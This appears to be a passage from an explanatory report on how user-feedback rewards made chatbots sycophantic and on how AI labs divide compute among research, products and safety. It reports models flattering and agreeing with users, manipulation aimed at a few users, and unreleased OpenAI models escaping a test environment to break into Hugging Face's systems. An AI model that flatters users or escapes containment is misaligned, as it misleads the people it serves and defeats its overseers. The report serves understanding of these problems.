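Sycophancy hasn't gone away either. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on one benchmark without special instructions, and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and ChatGPT adds its own instructions, but the gap shows that the model could be less agreeable than it was by default.

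### Which remedies address the cause

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help with flattery that users tire of, but not with flattery they keep enjoying. HH did well on daily return visits, and participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial felt increasingly understood. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but heavy use can't be taken as a sign of benefit. Asking people a month later whether the advice had worked would be a better measure.

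OpenAI's testers were right about HH, but expert reviewers can read only a tiny share of conversations. They could be most useful where users' ratings and the primary reward disagree, because the answer users prefer in those cases may be the worse one.

Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one before April 2025. HH's flattery was so blatant that even a simple test would probably have caught it. Williams and colleagues showed that a general test can miss manipulation aimed at a few users, so a lab also needs to inspect the conversations that received the most approval.

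Limiting the weight of user feedback, w, most directly addresses the problem in the business-plan example, but no single limit suits every request. In that example, the flattering answer scored higher than the candid one once w passed 0.5. On a delicate question about a marriage, the primary reward might barely distinguish the two answers, giving the candid one 0.72 and the flattering one 0.70. With the same user scores as before, the flattering answer would score higher at any w above 0.05, so a limit that is safe for business plans could be ten times too high for marriage advice.

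The same problem arises if a lab counts users' approval only when an answer is already good enough, as was suggested after Meta's experiment. With a threshold of 0.7 on the primary reward, the flattering answer about the business plan would get no credit for users' approval, but both answers to the personal question would score high enough for approval to count. The lab would need a better primary reward for such questions, or would have to ignore users' ratings of the answers.

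Labs can also find out why people prefer an answer. In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a prototype that pairs contested prompts with explicit, crowdsourced criteria for judging answers. Scores based on these criteria predicted how other people would rank answers. A lab could in principle keep a criterion such as "explains the risks" and drop one such as "takes my side". Someone would then have to decide which preferences count, a decision the lab can avoid if it relies on thumbs-up ratings.

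### The case for listening to users

User feedback also reveals real errors. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. No internal test covers everything people ask. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations users had flagged for factual errors. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, testing on flagged conversations favours the new model, but GPT-5.5 Instant also made 52.5% fewer invented claims on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law.

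Users who want the warmth itself are a harder case. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many found it cold, and one wrote that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the real number may have been several times higher.

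Some of these users were probably getting something valuable that science tests don't measure, and a lab that ignored them would be replacing their judgement with its own. The model may have harmed others among them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far the chatbot caused such crises. Someone who has become dependent on a model may defend it as sincerely as someone it has helped, so the strength of the protest doesn't show which group was larger.

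OpenAI now lets people choose ChatGPT's personality, with options such as "friendly" and "candid", so it can offer warmth without training every user's model towards it. OpenAI is still responsible for what the friendly version says about a bad plan, because a friendly tone doesn't require agreement. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers, which took the user's side, affected people's judgement, and changing the tone from warm to machine-like did not significantly change that effect.

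## Research and product priorities in the same company

How much a lab lets users' approval shape its models depends partly on whether researchers' or product teams' priorities prevail. The two groups share chips and many of the same engineers. Researchers want the chips for experiments, while product teams want them for serving customers. A product team may need a model by a launch date even if another month of training would make it better. Researchers also tend to measure success by what a model can do, and product teams by how many people use it or pay for it.

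### Where the compute goes

The most detailed estimates of compute spending are for OpenAI in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development. About a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Serving users cost roughly another $1.8 billion, according to press reports cited by the research group Epoch AI.

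| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

With proportions like these, a lab that suddenly needs more chips for customers has to take most of them from experiments. If OpenAI had needed another tenth of its 2024 compute for ChatGPT, cancelling every final training run wouldn't have freed enough. Experiments are also easy to postpone because no customer is waiting for them, but a lab needs them to choose the data mix and training settings for its next model.

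Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Final runs took about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. Denain and Wu estimated how much computation each model's training took and then priced the chip time, so the margins of error are wide. The shares measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

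By 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share had fallen, but the amount of compute it received had grown because the total roughly quadrupled during the year. Epoch AI puts research and development spending at about $9 billion in 2025, based on a projection, up from $5 billion. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that products are depriving research of compute.

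Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a ratio of a little over two to one. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic says in its stock market listing prospectus that it wants to keep improving this ratio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. If both articles measure compute spending the same way, the ratio was only about 1.4 to one in the first quarter.

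A lab can also raise this ratio by underfunding research. Suppose it earns $12 billion and spends $3 billion on serving and $3 billion on research, for a ratio of 2.0. Cutting research by $1 billion raises the ratio to 2.4 immediately, but the resulting weaker model may not reduce revenue for a year or more. The ratio is therefore a poor way to set a research budget, though it is a reasonable way to judge whether a business can cover its costs.

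### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, weeks after Google's Gemini 3 overtook the company's models on LM Arena. He told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, above all through "better use of user signals". This kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

The Wall Street Journal article that Low reproduces describes a disagreement that had been building for years. Fidji Simo, who then led OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT. Simo wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, and wanted users to discover its existing features before the company built new ones. Researchers had focused on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were good at hard questions but often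 too slow for everyday requests such as drafting an email. Executives also overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release.

A spokeswoman denied that the two philosophies conflicted. She said OpenAI planned to use wide adoption to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outthink people at almost all tasks. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, presented the code red as ordinary business discipline. *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling it "a way of forcing company focus" at a company doing "a bazillion things".

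The GPT-5.2 dispute was over a date, and one side lost, though the spokeswoman may be right about the long-term strategy. It is less clear that research lost out in the code red as a whole. Altman held back OpenAI's advertising plans as well as Sora, so much of what he delayed was commercial. Neither article names a language-model or reasoning project that lost compute. The account of two rival camps also comes from unnamed people, who may have had their own reasons to describe it that way.

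In March 2026 OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to the coding agent Codex, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), and it wound down the Sora app. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the decision that spring in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI's two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and it didn't have enough compute even for those. Sora's models also had a different design from the GPT series, so the company would have had to keep improving two separate technologies.

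OpenAI kept image generation, which was very popular in ChatGPT. It was built on the GPT architecture, so it also benefited from work on the main models. OpenAI continued research on Sora's technology, but for robotics. Apparently, the company was willing to cut even a popular product if it needed its own line of research.

### Behind on products and on pretraining

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps and fallen behind where it wanted to be, both in product direction and "specifically on pretraining in research". His account doesn't fit the idea that products gained at the expense of research, since both had suffered.

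The December 2025 code red probably didn't cause the pretraining problem, because it would have had little time to put pretraining visibly behind by August. A new base model takes most of a year or longer to develop, and Brockman described the one OpenAI was preparing in spring 2026 as the result of perhaps two years of research.

An earlier sign was that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI, an outside observer, infers that using more would have taken extra time, which OpenAI probably didn't want to spend because of strong market pressure. The Journal article suggests that a research decision also contributed, because OpenAI's researchers turned to reasoning, which also needed a lot of compute, when the gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing. Commercial pressure and this decision could both have held back pretraining,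 and Altman's remark doesn't distinguish between them.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions but had neglected the "last mile of usability". Its models had never been exposed to real companies' code, which is much messier than contest problems. Anthropic was ahead there. From about the middle of 2025, an OpenAI team looked for these gaps and built training environments in which the model had to handle real software work, including odd interruptions. Contest scores had made OpenAI look like the leader in coding, but many developers were choosing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

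By spring 2026, Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up, because people tended to prefer its coding product in direct comparisons. But by August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and much else, so these figures don't prove Brockman wrong about quality.

In response, OpenAI combined the product and computing teams for Codex and ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), and Brockman took charge of most product and business operations. He had spent much of the previous 18 months on the infrastructure for training, so one person now knew both training and products well. That may settle arguments about chips faster, but a chip being used for research still can't serve products at the same time.

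### Revenue as the main metric

On 3 December 2026, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important metric (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, citing Bloomberg). He said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and called weekly users a proxy that needs a second step to become revenue.

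Discounting means counting money less the later it arrives. In its usual form, the calculation is

time-discounted revenue = Σ R_t / (1 + d)^t

where R_t is the revenue expected t years from now and d is the annual discount rate. Suppose that d is 20%. Revenue of $100 million in six months is then worth $91 million today, and the same amount in two years is worth $69 million. The slower project wins if it earns at least 32% more. If d is 100%, it has to earn 2.8 times as much. OpenAI hasn't published its rate, so the name of the metric alone doesn't show how strongly it favours quick projects.

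Brockman wrote in the memo that two years is "an eternity" in AI and that most projects should aim for about six months. Taken literally, this would have ruled out the two years of research behind the 2026 base model, but he made exceptions. A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), adds that Brockman expected general reasoning models to be OpenAI's steadiest investment and the most important basis of its revenue for the next two years. Long-term bets such as AI drug development would also continue.

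The memo protects the core models and puts the pressure on other projects. Those that are neither close to a sale nor clearly part of the main reasoning model are probably most at risk. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist business pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The same passage links research to revenue through efficiency, because a company that needs less compute for each task has more left to sell.

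The switch from weekly users to revenue as the metric also changes which users matter most. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers. Every user counts equally in the weekly total, but revenue gives more weight to subscribers and especially to businesses, whose payments overtook those of consumers in July 2026. Labs don't train on most business customers' data by default, so OpenAI can learn least from the conversations of some of the customers it now has the strongest reason to please.

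A lab that targets revenue might also have less incentive to train a flattering model than one that targets daily visits, since a company is unlikely to buy a coding agent for its compliments. But subscriptions depend on people wanting to come back, and advertising earns more when they stay longer.

The memo shows what OpenAI's leaders want, but it is too recent to have affected any model. Its causes are also hard to separate. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and on the day Brockman sent the memo, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target. Either the planned listing or the shortfall would be enough to explain why the memo discusses revenue.

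### How other labs connect the two sides

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with those of other people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal room to turn down revenue, but it doesn't specify how many chips research should get.

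Coding may be Anthropic's most important link between product and research. Its customers pay for an agent that writes software, and its own staff use such agents to build the next model. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making this the core business plan. He says it describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

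*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own work (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents instead.

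If a better coding agent both speeds up research and brings in money, research and product teams have little reason to disagree about building it. But the evidence for faster research comes from a company's study of itself, and the company did not assign the tools to employees at random. Employees may have adopted them when they had more work to finish. More code per person also doesn't mean better experiments or better models.

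Research and product priorities align unusually well in coding, because the people who build the product also use it and a program can check much of its output. The priorities align less well for other customers. Brockman said that OpenAI had originally built the Codex app for software engineers, and that people who didn't program ran into errors that only a developer would understand. Even in coding, research and product compete for chips, since an agent working for an Anthropic researcher uses capacity that could have served a customer.

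Google and Meta have brought research and product together partly by reorganising. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the Gemini app team would move into Google DeepMind, saying this would improve feedback loops and get new models into the app faster. In a June 2025 memo to staff, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI research and product teams into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's experiment with Love reactions, which began before that change, shows that closely connecting research and product lets a lab quickly try new training on live users but doesn't stop it from choosing a poor reward.

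Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, both labs also share their parent companies' chips with cloud customers and other AI products. Epoch AI can't tell exactly how Google divides its chips, so its estimate of Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. For Meta's lab, the range is 0.6 million to 1.6 million. Google also supplies computing that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, so a Google researcher who wants more chips may be competing with Search, cloud customers or a rival lab.

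### Whether products help research

Brockman makes a strong case that product work helps research. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had moved beyond testing on benchmarks and now had to see its technology in real use to develop it further. Sales pay for experiments, and customers bring tasks that researchers wouldn't have invented, such as working in a messy codebase. Customers also notice faults that tests miss, as Claude's users did with infrastructure bugs in 2025.

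Serving a product can also improve research choices. Brockman said that OpenAI used to focus on how capable pretraining could make a model and paid less attention to the cost of running it, but now balances the two. A model that is cheaper to run for customers is also cheaper to train with reinforcement learning, because the model has to write huge numbers of answers during that training.

However, products draw attention to work that will show results soon. A new ChatGPT feature can raise subscriptions within a quarter, and the team that built it can point to the increase. An improvement in pretraining may help every product a year later, but by then prices, features and rival models will have changed, so it is hard to credit the pretraining team with any particular sale. Brockman argues that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, but a team that plans six months ahead still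 has good reason to leave that work to someone else. Product work also takes engineers' time away from research, as when they spend months making ChatGPT faster instead of developing a new training method.

OpenAI's reasoning models are probably the best example of what short-term measures can miss. The company previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024. GPT-4o was then more useful for most of what people asked ChatGPT, and internal dashboards tracked how much GPT-4o added to daily use. A lab that allocated its chips by daily use would probably have given o1 very few. Two years later, Brockman expected reasoning models to be OpenAI's largest source of revenue.

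But o1 is one successful bet, and people remember successes. Sora was also ambitious and technically impressive, and OpenAI gave up on it as a product. A lab can't tell in advance which of its unpopular projects is the next o1. Benchmark scores won't settle this either, since improvements in them explain little of the growth in business use. OpenAI seems to have responded by reserving compute for one long-term programme and demanding quick results from most of the rest. This works well if the company has picked the right programme, but otherwise it has few alternatives.

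### Safety as a third claim

Safety work needs the same chips, staff and time as research and product work, and it can conflict with both. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

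Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models to produce answers) to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The move may matter more than the dates, because a team can't simply catch up on work it never did.

The delay hurts research more than current sales. Existing Claude models stayed available, and the postponed model would probably not have earned anything for months. Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or customers in the meantime. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause could reduce revenue sooner than the delay would.

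A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic then slowed down alone, at least briefly. Either the company changed its mind, or it doesn't think a six-week delay needs its rivals' agreement.

OpenAI paused some of its research for safety reasons after a security breach in July 2026. Unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold late that month. GPT-6 Astra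 still came out on 3 September, so the pauses delayed research but did not delay the next flagship model for long.

Safety work also uses compute after training resumes. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely with the kind of work. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion running agents would spend about another $200 million monitoring them, on compute that its research and product teams could otherwise use.

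Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to develop the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing. Anthropic's delay in November was again one company's decision, and Anthropic can end it on its own.
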